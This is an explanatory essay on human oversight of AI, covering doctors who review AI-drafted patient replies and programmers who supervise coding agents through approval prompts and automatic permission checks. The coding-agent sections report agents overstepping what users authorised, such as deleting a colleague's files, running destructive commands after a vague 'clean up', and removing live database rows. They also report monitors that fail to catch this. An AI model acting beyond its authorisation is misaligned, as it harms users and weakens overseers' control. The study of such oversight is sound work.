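Real decisions rarely come with such clear figures, partly because some failures are worse than others. An MRI reader can fail by ordering an unnecessary second scan or by missing a tumour. If the algorithm fails 30% of the time and the expert 40%, the expert is still the better choice when the algorithm's average failure does more than a third more damage. People have good reason to ask how harmful each one's failures are when the stakes are high, because a small difference can then matter a great deal.

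An average can also hide the cases where the algorithm is weak. If one scan in five is unusual, an algorithm that reads 80% of common scans correctly but only 30% of unusual ones has an overall success rate of 70%. A doctor who gets 60% of both kinds right is worse overall but twice as good on the unusual scans. If the unusual scans also tend to be the serious ones, a hospital is right to send its gravest cases to the doctor. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly note that large adjustments to a model's forecasts can improve accuracy when the forecaster has information that the model lacks.

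These reasons justify investigating, but they don't justify preferring humans in every important case. Someone who wants a human expert for serious decisions should be able to name the kind of case in which the expert does better. Nothing in Filiz and colleagues' experiments suggested that such a case existed.

People who want to increase trust in algorithms should be equally cautious. Filiz and colleagues conclude from the 2023 results that sellers of medical or investment algorithms should use neutral words and avoid pointing out general risks unnecessarily. That might well lead more people to choose the algorithm. But it would help them only if the algorithm were better for cases like theirs, and a reminder of what could go wrong often prompts a buyer to check.

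Some people may accept a worse result because they think a human owes the decision to the person it affects. A defendant might reasonably want a lawyer, and not only a program, to read the case file. It seems too quick to call this preference irrational, as a test based on expected earnings must. But the loss of accuracy would be large. If the lawyer were right 60% of the time and the program 70%, ten more defendants in every hundred would have their files assessed wrongly, and some of them would presumably have preferred the program. A court could also have a lawyer read the file alongside the program's assessment, an option the students didn't have.

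Wanting to decide for oneself is easier to defend when the same person bears the consequences. Bartling and colleagues' participants gave up some of their own money to stay in charge, and paying for something one values is not a mistake. In the MRI and passenger scenarios, most of the consequences would fall on other people. A doctor who prefers to read scans unaided, but is less accurate than the program, exposes patients to more errors to satisfy that preference.

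## Doctors who review AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors in many hospitals now face a choice similar to the students' choice between a program and a doctor for reading MRI scans, but with real patients. When a patient writes to them, an AI drafts a reply, which the doctor can edit, approve unchanged or replace. The doctor has the final say over every message. So far the drafts have saved doctors little time, and in a simulation of the work, doctors failed to fix about two-thirds of the drafts that contained serious errors, even though this arrangement seems to offer both speed and control.

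### From the patient's message to the reply

Patients send messages through a portal, a secure website or app linked to their medical record. The number of messages rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). Office visits also rose, so the messages added to the usual work. More than 100 health systems use AI to help with the messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

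*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI-drafted replies worked at a Dutch university hospital, using software from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. One AI model categorized each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. A second model, GPT-4, wrote a draft using the message, instructions for that category and selected facts from the record, such as the patient's age, allergies, medicines and future appointments. The doctor then saw the message and the draft, and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank reply. For safety, the software had no option to send a draft immediately.

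In one case, a patient asked when to send a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft advised waiting until the virus had cleared, which could take up to three weeks. The doctor replied with some sympathy, told the patient to wait four weeks, and explained what further tests might follow. The doctor used the final say to change the medical advice as well as the tone.

### How much time the drafts save

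Early results were disappointing. UC San Diego Health was one of the first health systems to build AI-drafted replies into its records software. According to *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, 122 physicians there spent longer reading messages once they had drafts, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. They still valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point.

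Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues timed 919 replies by 100 doctors in the spring of 2024 and found much the same. These are median times, so the reading and writing columns don't add up to the total:

| How the doctor replied | Replies | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank reply | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From the draft, keeping at least a tenth of it | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
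| From the draft, replacing nearly all of it | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

Doctors who kept part of the draft wrote faster but read for longer, and the four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Doctors started from the draft in 58% of replies, but in most of those cases they replaced nearly all of it, so only about a quarter of all replies kept a meaningful amount of the AI's text.

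Neurologists started from the AI's draft in 95% of their replies, and oncologists in only 21%. The hospital gave the AI the same instructions for every specialty, so the drafts may have suited neurologists' messages better. The difference therefore doesn't show that doctors keep more control when the illness is more serious.

Drafts that staff don't use also take time to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health workers at a large health system in New York City used the drafts only 19.4% of the time. Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, against 355 for those written from scratch, according to NYU Stern. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. If 100 messages arrive and staff answer 20, starting four of those answers from the draft,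 the drafts save about a minute and a half in total. Glancing at each of the other 96 drafts for one second would use up that time.

*AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026), the largest study so far, covers 983,154 replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center, which introduced the drafts in December 2024. Turnaround time rose by 8.6% overall afterward, but was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft. One likely explanation for the difference is that clinicians used drafts mainly for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. Turnaround time also doesn't measure working time, because a message can sit unread for hours and then take a minute to answer.

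The drafts didn't significantly change the total amount of after-hours work at Columbia, but clinicians who used them were 4.52 percentage points more likely to answer messages sent outside clinic hours before the clinic reopened. Yesil thinks ready-made text made it easier to answer from home. That is good for a worried patient, but a tool meant to reduce burnout isn't supposed to encourage work outside clinic hours.

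*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how doctors spend their editing time. Doctors spent the most time per message on those that interpreted clinical findings, but the most time in total on scheduling edits, because these were so frequent. The first result fits the idea that people take more care when the stakes are higher, though interpreting a finding is also harder than moving an appointment. The second suggests that a hospital could save a lot of time by giving the AI better access to the calendar, without giving it more clinical responsibility.

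Most of these figures come from models that are now old. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing where each draft came from. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.27 and 4.39 for systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. The clinicians also expected the newer systems' drafts to need less editing, though the study didn't time any. Better drafts may well save more time than the hospital studies found, but they also give a busy doctor less reason to read closely.

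### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Studies of working hospitals mostly record how long doctors take and how much they edit the drafts, not whether they catch mistakes. Biro and colleagues examined whether doctors catch them in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (2025). They gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI draft to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

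Doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor fixed all four, and the others each "sent" at least one faulty reply.

*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address each error, and that 35% to 45% (seven to nine doctors) sent the faulty draft unedited. So for each error, at least four doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in. The amount of editing, which many hospital studies measure, is therefore a poor guide to how well doctors are checking.

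Only five doctors flagged the child's illness, according to Medical Economics. No other error got past more doctors, although this one was probably the most dangerous of the four. The draft made an emergency look like an upset stomach, and someone who wants more control when more is at stake has to notice the stakes first.

Of the 20 doctors, 95% found the drafts helpful, 90% found them trustworthy and 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload. Three-quarters thought the drafts were safe to use, although nearly all of them had just approved an unsafe one.

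### What the final say was worth

In the cost model, reviewing a draft prevents an average loss of *c·p·L*. Doctors in the simulation caught about one third of the faulty drafts, which gives the catch rate, *c*. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, so *p* was 22%. Sending every draft unread would have put a serious error in 22% of replies, and after the doctors' review about 15% still had one. Their review therefore prevented an average loss of 0.074·*L* per draft, compared with 0.22·*L* for perfect review.

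Real drafts presumably contain serious errors much less often. Suppose one in 200 does, a serious error costs $100,000, and a review takes $5 of a doctor's time (all invented numbers). Sending a draft unread then costs $500 on average. Review by a doctor who catches a third of errors lowers that to about $338, including the doctor's time, and review by one who catches 90% lowers it to $55. Even the weaker review is easily worth $5, so a low catch rate doesn't justify sending medical advice unread. But the weaker review still misses two-thirds of serious errors, and a patient who sees a doctor's name under the reply will probably assume the risk is lower than it is.

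In the Dutch hospital, writing a reply took almost the same time as reviewing a draft, so a doctor's choice between them depends almost entirely on which produces fewer errors, whatever the stakes. For the lettings manager in the earlier example, writing took much longer than reviewing, so only high stakes could justify it. With the invented figures, a reviewed draft still contains a serious error once in 300 replies. Whether a patient's question is fairly minor or grave, a doctor should use the drafts only if she makes serious errors more often than that when writing alone.

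The catch rate is uncertain because it comes from 20 doctors and only four errors, and other kinds of error might be easier to spot. Doctors could also do better with a patient they know than with a fictitious child, or worse when answering messages at ten in the evening.

### Why doctors miss the errors

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Medical Economics lists other possible reasons, including exhaustion, a tendency to see what they expect, and difficulty thinking of another diagnosis once the AI has offered a plausible one. The simulation didn't test these explanations against each other.

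Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of speech technology for clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. That implies they caught nearly 90% of the errors. Errors in those notes were so common that a reviewer would expect to find some, and a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, whereas a language model's bad advice is usually well written.

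*For the record* points out that omissions are especially hard to find because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. To notice that a reply about a stomach bug should mention diabetes, a doctor has to diagnose the child from the original message, which is most of the work of answering it unaided. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because at least 13 of the 20 doctors also missed the visible typo in the name of the medicine.

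Doctors can catch some errors only by checking information that isn't on the screen. The Dutch software gave the AI selected facts from the record, and a doctor who wants to compare the draft with anything else, such as notes from the last appointment, may have to search the record. Doctors who kept part of the draft started their reply a median of 53 seconds after viewing the message. That is enough time to read a short message and draft, but it leaves little time to look things up.

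Doctors also let through problems they have noticed. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors at an Indian hospital answer common questions about cataract surgery. When the doctors could edit drafts by GPT-4o directly, they changed only 34 of 144. One draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair. The doctor reviewing it would have said two weeks, but he left it alone because it was "not completely wrong", so the reply gave the AI's advice instead of his.

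This may happen often, because AI drafts differ greatly from what clinicians would write. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts by small models that a hospital could run itself with replies by paid clinicians who weren't under the usual time pressure. Without special training or guidance, the models' drafts covered about 26% of what the clinicians wrote, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. The models were particularly weak at asking patients for more information, which is often the right response to an ambiguous symptom.

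Seegmiller and colleagues treat the mismatch as the editing a clinician would have to do. Clinicians who saw the draft first might edit far less, as the eye doctors did. The two studies used different models and questions, so their figures can't be compared directly. But when doctors approve replies that differ from what they would have written, they lose control in a way that records of their edits can't show. This is harmless when both versions are good advice. Standard answers may even help patients who would otherwise hear "next day" from one surgeon and "next week" from another, as one of the eye doctors pointed out.

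### Doctors who write unaided

None of this shows that patients would be safer without the drafts, because doctors also make mistakes on their own. Biro and colleagues gave all 20 doctors drafts, so their simulation can't show how many would have recognised the child's illness without one. Perhaps most would have, since they would have had to think of a diagnosis themselves.

Sharma and colleagues did include unaided writing. Their doctors answered 144 questions in each of three ways, and other doctors from the same hospital rated the answers without knowing which was which:

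| Way of answering | Average time | Average length | Harmful ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52.0 s | 90 characters | 14 |
| Editing the AI's draft | 27.9 s | 335 characters | 7 |
| Telling the AI what to change | 46.4 s | 352 characters | 5 |

Doctors were faster when they worked from a draft, and their answers were significantly more accurate and complete, as well as less harmful. One doctor described worrying, when writing alone, "Am I forgetting something?" For these questions, following the common-sense advice to write important texts oneself would have taken longer and made the answers worse.

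The unaided answers were very short, which probably explains some of the difference. Doctors typing their sixteenth answer for a study, with no patient waiting, may leave out warnings they would give in the clinic. The questions were also general, such as whether to rest after surgery, and the AI probably does best on questions like these. No message described an emergency that seemed minor. In the earlier paper *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, primary care doctors compared AI drafts with clinicians' real replies. They rated the two about equally on information and preferred the drafts' communication, but they found the drafts unhelpful or irrelevant more often than the real replies.

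The lower harm may be mostly due to GPT-4o rather than to the doctors' reviewing, since the doctors left more than three-quarters of the drafts unchanged in the direct-editing condition. They did fix some errors. One draft said that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and a doctor corrected it to say that they do. Another told patients to fast for six hours, when two is enough under a local anaesthetic.

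Doctors saved time almost entirely on the drafts they didn't edit. When they edited one, the reply took 50.2 seconds on average, almost the same as writing from scratch.

### Designs that might catch more errors

In the third way of answering, the doctors typed an instruction and the AI revised its draft, highlighting the changes. They couldn't edit the text themselves. They revised more drafts this way, 51 instead of 34, and other doctors rated the results as significantly less harmful than directly edited ones. This is modest evidence that the way people edit affects safety. But each revised answer took 85.3 seconds, far longer than writing one, and the AI sometimes got the instructions wrong, such as when it was asked to remove the third sentence of an answer and deleted the second.

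Sharma and colleagues also propose safeguards that they didn't test. Hospitals could audit replies from time to time, which seems sensible, particularly if the auditors also look at unedited drafts. Trained nurses or counsellors could check most answers and pass the risky ones to doctors. That would save doctors' time, but it depends on the nurses or counsellors recognising the risk, and 15 of 20 doctors didn't recognise it in the child's case. They also propose making doctors justify their edits, which could easily backfire because it adds work for doctors who correct drafts but not for those who approve them unread.

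A more promising suggestion is to reverse the order, so that the doctor writes a brief answer and the AI corrects the grammar and polishes it. The doctor would then have to decide what was wrong with the child before reading any mention of a stomach virus. This need not involve much typing, since the eye doctors' unaided answers averaged only 90 characters.

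## Programmers who supervise coding agents

A programmer working with a coding agent may have to approve dozens of actions in an afternoon, many of them short technical commands whose effects don't appear on the screen. A doctor, by comparison, approves one reply at a time and can read all of it before it goes out. Most programmers approve nearly everything, and experienced ones often turn off the approval requests and watch the agent instead. In one large experiment, paid testers stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, while an automatic check stopped nearly nine in ten.

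### What an approval prompt asks

Suppose a lettings office has software that emails rent reminders, and tenants have started getting each one twice. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix the fault. The agent's language model picks an action, such as opening a file, and a program on the programmer's computer carries it out and returns the result. The model uses that result to pick its next action, and this repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs the programmer's input. The agent might read six files, change two lines, run the tests and then propose clearing the queue of unsent reminders.

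An approval prompt pauses a coding agent and shows its next action, which the programmer can allow or refuse. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In another mode, a second AI model makes those decisions instead of the programmer.

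Programmers can read and test a code change before they release it, and restore the old version if it fails. But when they approve an agent's request to clear a queue of reminders, the action takes effect at once and may leave no trace in the code. The approval prompt could look the same whether the queue is live or belongs to a test copy of the software. Clearing the test queue does the office no harm, but clearing the live one means hundreds of tenants miss a reminder.

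*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents use files, examined 290 reports. In 31 of them, approval prompts didn't tell users enough to make an informed decision, typically because they showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without any prompts.

### From approving each step to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

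Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than newer users did, which suggests they weren't simply giving up control as they got used to it. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. More experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The second method takes much less clicking and may be the only practical one for long tasks, since few people would keep approving actions for 45 minutes. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

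Developers describe a similar method. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, 57% of whom said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of supervision than it seems, because experienced users may also get more work out of each turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and rated how well each user seemed to know the task. A novice's message set off about five actions by the agent, and an expert's about 12. Knowing a task isn't the same as having used Claude Code for a long time. But if the two go together, the rates would be roughly

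5% ÷ 5 = 1 interruption per 100 actions for new users, and

9% ÷ 12 = 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions for experienced users.

So experienced users could be interrupting more turns while stepping in on a smaller share of actions.

People also interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to danger. The most common reason in the Anthropic data was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The control people gain by watching is therefore mainly the ability to steer the work.

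Watching a coding agent work seems a good replacement for approving each step, as long as someone can undo what the agent does. Suppose an agent is working on reminder software. If it starts rewriting the wrong part, the programmer can stop it after a minute and restore the old files. But watching can't replace approval for an action no one can undo, such as clearing the live queue, which takes a fraction of a second and is finished before the programmer notices.

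Part of the change may also come from how Claude Code worked at the time. It asked for approval by default, so people who disliked the prompts had to find the setting that removed them, which takes experience. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Supervising coding agents takes effort. Of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it harder to monitor an agent while doing other work were somewhat more likely to say this. Agents save time partly by letting programmers do other work, but programmers watch the agents least closely while doing it.

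### Complex work and risky work

One result in the February study seems to contradict the idea that people keep more control when the stakes are higher. Besides Claude Code, Anthropic studied agents that other companies had built on its models. It counted tool calls, the individual actions an agent takes with a tool. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

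But complexity and stakes are different. A compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run, is very hard to write, yet a failed attempt may waste only time. Changing one digit in the rent that the lettings software charges is easy and could affect every tenant. Complex tasks also take more steps, so approving each step is less practical, and experienced users may take on more complex tasks. Both explanations come from Anthropic, and neither has much to do with how much people would lose if something went wrong.

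The study also scored risk separately. Claude, the company's own AI model, rated nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for the harm they could do if something went wrong, and from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent was acting. The researchers then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions:

| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
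| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks of a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

These examples suggest that agents get less freedom when the risk is higher, but they come from lists of the riskiest and the most autonomous groups, and selecting examples this way can make two unrelated scores look inversely related. Few groups scored high on both. The riskiest group scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, although it was probably a security test and not real work.

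The autonomy score also doesn't measure approval, since an agent that follows exact instructions scores low even if nobody checks what it does. The figures of 87% and 67% compare simple tasks with complex ones, and the study doesn't compare low-risk tasks with high-risk ones in the same way. The study is therefore consistent with the stakes thesis but supports it only weakly. The human involvement figures are also upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there wasn't one.

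Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. If software could reliably identify irreversible actions, a person could review all of them by checking fewer than one action in a hundred.

### What developers say and what they approve

When asked directly, most developers say they want more control over agents when the stakes are higher. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 70.1% said they oversee an agent more closely when the work is important or risky, and 76.6% said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them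 before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code.

Their reported habits fit this less well. Wu and colleagues asked about seven kinds of action, and 64% of developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Among careful code reviewers, the share was 61%. Developers were least likely to say this about reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and most likely to say it about using the internet or connected tools (36%), so they seem to distinguish a little by risk.

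But the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where failures can cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of the seven kinds without close review more often than other developers did. The stakes thesis predicts the opposite. These developers might get more prompts, or rely on later tests and colleagues to catch mistakes. The survey can't distinguish these explanations from carelessness.

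How much freedom an agent gets depends more on who is using it than on the kind of work. In the same survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security explained 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% is unexplained and could partly reflect developers adjusting to the stakes of particular tasks. Many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session, so a developer who relaxes it for harmless tests may forget to tighten it before working on the live system.

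### Prompts and plans

By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company blames approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

One developer told Salerno and colleagues that approval prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said, "I'm not going to read anything." A third of the survey respondents had become less careful about these requests over time.

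A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, though. If 97% of the requests are fine, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97%, and so will someone who refuses 3% at random without reading any of them.

By contrast, when the agent describes how it plans to do a task and asks for approval, users reject 39% of the plans, so they evidently do read some of what it shows them. Plans also give users more to disagree with than individual commands do. The programmer fixing the reminders may have a strong opinion on whether to repair the old email code or replace it, but none about a command that lists the files in a folder.

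This is consistent with how people divide the work. In the sessions Anthropic examined for its study of expertise, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on adjusting how often coding agents consult people, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin oversight during configuration and planning, before there is anything to approve.

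Reviewing a plan is a good way to control an agent because one decision can redirect an hour of work. But it is unreliable for catching a dangerous command, since the agent may not generate the command until halfway through the task. Someone who approved a sensible plan for fixing the reminders would have had no chance to object to clearing the queue.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

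Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to join a coding study of how well people review individual prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. The vendor recorded what each tester did, and Anthropic ran its automatic check on the same commands.

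The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, or about 5%, which was below their average catch rate. Adding them to the check would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

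Testers also did worse later in long sessions, blocking about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, compared with about 17% early on. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, and it fits what Bainbridge wrote about people who watch for rare events. But people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the 5% may partly reflect a less careful group of testers.

Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, since testers missed 83% of the commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work. Or they may not have understood the commands, or not have cared because they had nothing to lose.

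That last possibility is the main weakness of the experiment. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Someone might reasonably allow a command to delete everything in a disposable environment but refuse it on a computer that holds five years of work. Since the stakes were the same for everyone, the experiment can't show how much better people do when a mistake would hurt them.

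Low stakes don't always produce such poor results, however. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, so the stakes were low. In one group, 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, although they spent only about eight seconds on each decision.

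The actions in this simulation were described in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and more than a third of them should have been refused. Programmers see technical commands, nearly all of which are harmless. The comparison suggests that people can review an agent's actions reasonably well if they understand them and expect to find problems. The comparison isn't fair, though, because whether a lounge pass is unwanted is partly a matter of taste. Most people let the agent call the airport, which nobody had asked it to do, but few let it post publicly that they were travelling.

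### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automatic check in real use. It studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that allowed this use of their data. An AI model rated how much harm each session did and how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

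Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved people's own work. But the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and a user needs to know how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety system flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automatic ones. The flagged manual sessions would include about six seriously harmful ones and the flagged automatic sessions about seven, so automatic review would be slightly worse overall. If the system flags both kinds equally often, automatic review is much better.

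Users also chose their own mode, which may bias the comparison between manual approval and the automatic check. If people want more control when the stakes are high, they will keep manual approval for work on live databases and use the automatic check for experiments at home. Manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if manual approval prevented many of them.

The company was studying a product that it sells and was about to make the default, and it chose which tests to publish. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, agreed that constant approval is a poor safeguard, but noted that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through and wanted more independent confirmation. The check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers stopped 13.6%, so the check would probably still have stopped more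 if the testers had been several times more careful. This gap doesn't show how reliable the check is with less obvious dangers.

### Reviewing actions by their consequences

Automatic review roughly matches oversight to the stakes of each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, because programmers can inspect them later and usually restore the old version. Most other actions, including commands and anything that affects other systems, go to the second AI model.

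That model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It checks whether an action would destroy something, send data outside, weaken security or affect other people's work, and whether the user authorised it. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass rechecks them. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

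In one case inside the company, an agent had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors, and the check flagged them before they ran. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by employees, the system wrongly blocked only 0.4%.

But it also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had permitted it. A user had said something like "clean up" a set of changes, and the model treated this as consent for a destructive command the user had never mentioned.

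An independent test found far more of these errors. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The automatic checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24. In one example, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of work tickets but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved it.

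The checks usually lacked the rule they needed to recognize that an action went too far. For 132 of the 143 actions that did, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule the action broke. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to the request, for instance that the agent could delete only the user's own files, the checks missed 8% to 26% of those actions instead of 67% to 92%. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Switching to a stronger model didn't consistently help.

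When the agents did the tasks again with the rules included, none of them proposed an action that went too far in 384 attempts. A sentence typed at the start worked better than any later check, and it takes little effort if the user knows what to type. Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key to a set of deliberately ambiguous tasks, whereas a real user has to foresee what the agent might get wrong.

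Even a clear request isn't enough to predict what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing temporary files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, a different configuration file makes it delete the source code and its history too. The paper's system, Caper, saves a copy of a sealed environment's state before running each command there. It then lists what changed, and an AI model compares the changes with the user's request. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the saved copy. Across 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% with the best of six existing systems.

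This handles the reminder queue problem better than a prompt does, because the reviewer would learn how many reminders had disappeared. The actions that people most want to approve beforehand, such as sending an email, are also the hardest to try out safely. Restoring a saved copy doesn't retrieve a sent email, so Caper switches off network access during the trial run.

### Reviewing high-stakes changes in person

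Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It seems odd to bring people back for the most important actions when, in its experiment, they caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and software caught 89%.

The simplest answer is that the person doesn't have to replace the software. Suppose the automatic check misses 11% of dangerous actions and a person then reviews whatever it allows, catching a share *c* of the rest. In the cost model, the extra review pays when

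*c*·0.11·*p*·*L* > *r*.

Suppose one action in 200 is dangerous and each review costs $5 of a programmer's time (both numbers are invented). If the programmer catches 5% of the dangerous actions the check missed, as the testers did, a review is worth its cost only when more than about $180,000 is at stake. If the programmer catches 60%, the threshold falls to about $15,000. A routine edit puts far less than either amount at stake, but an outage at a large company could easily cost more than $180,000.

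The recommendation makes most sense if people review better when they see a few serious requests instead of dozens of trivial ones. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In another group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the user. People in that group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than those who decided on all 18. However, 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

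Giving programmers better information may help more than showing them fewer approval prompts. In the developer survey, people who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems, though they may simply be more careful people. Still, a prompt that read "this will delete 412 unsent reminders from the live system" would be hard to approve by mistake.

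Automatic review became the default in Claude Code on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and a later release extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users at companies that adopted it completed about 25% more sets of code changes, although the keenest users may have adopted it first. In October, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps, which many people use for work other than programming.

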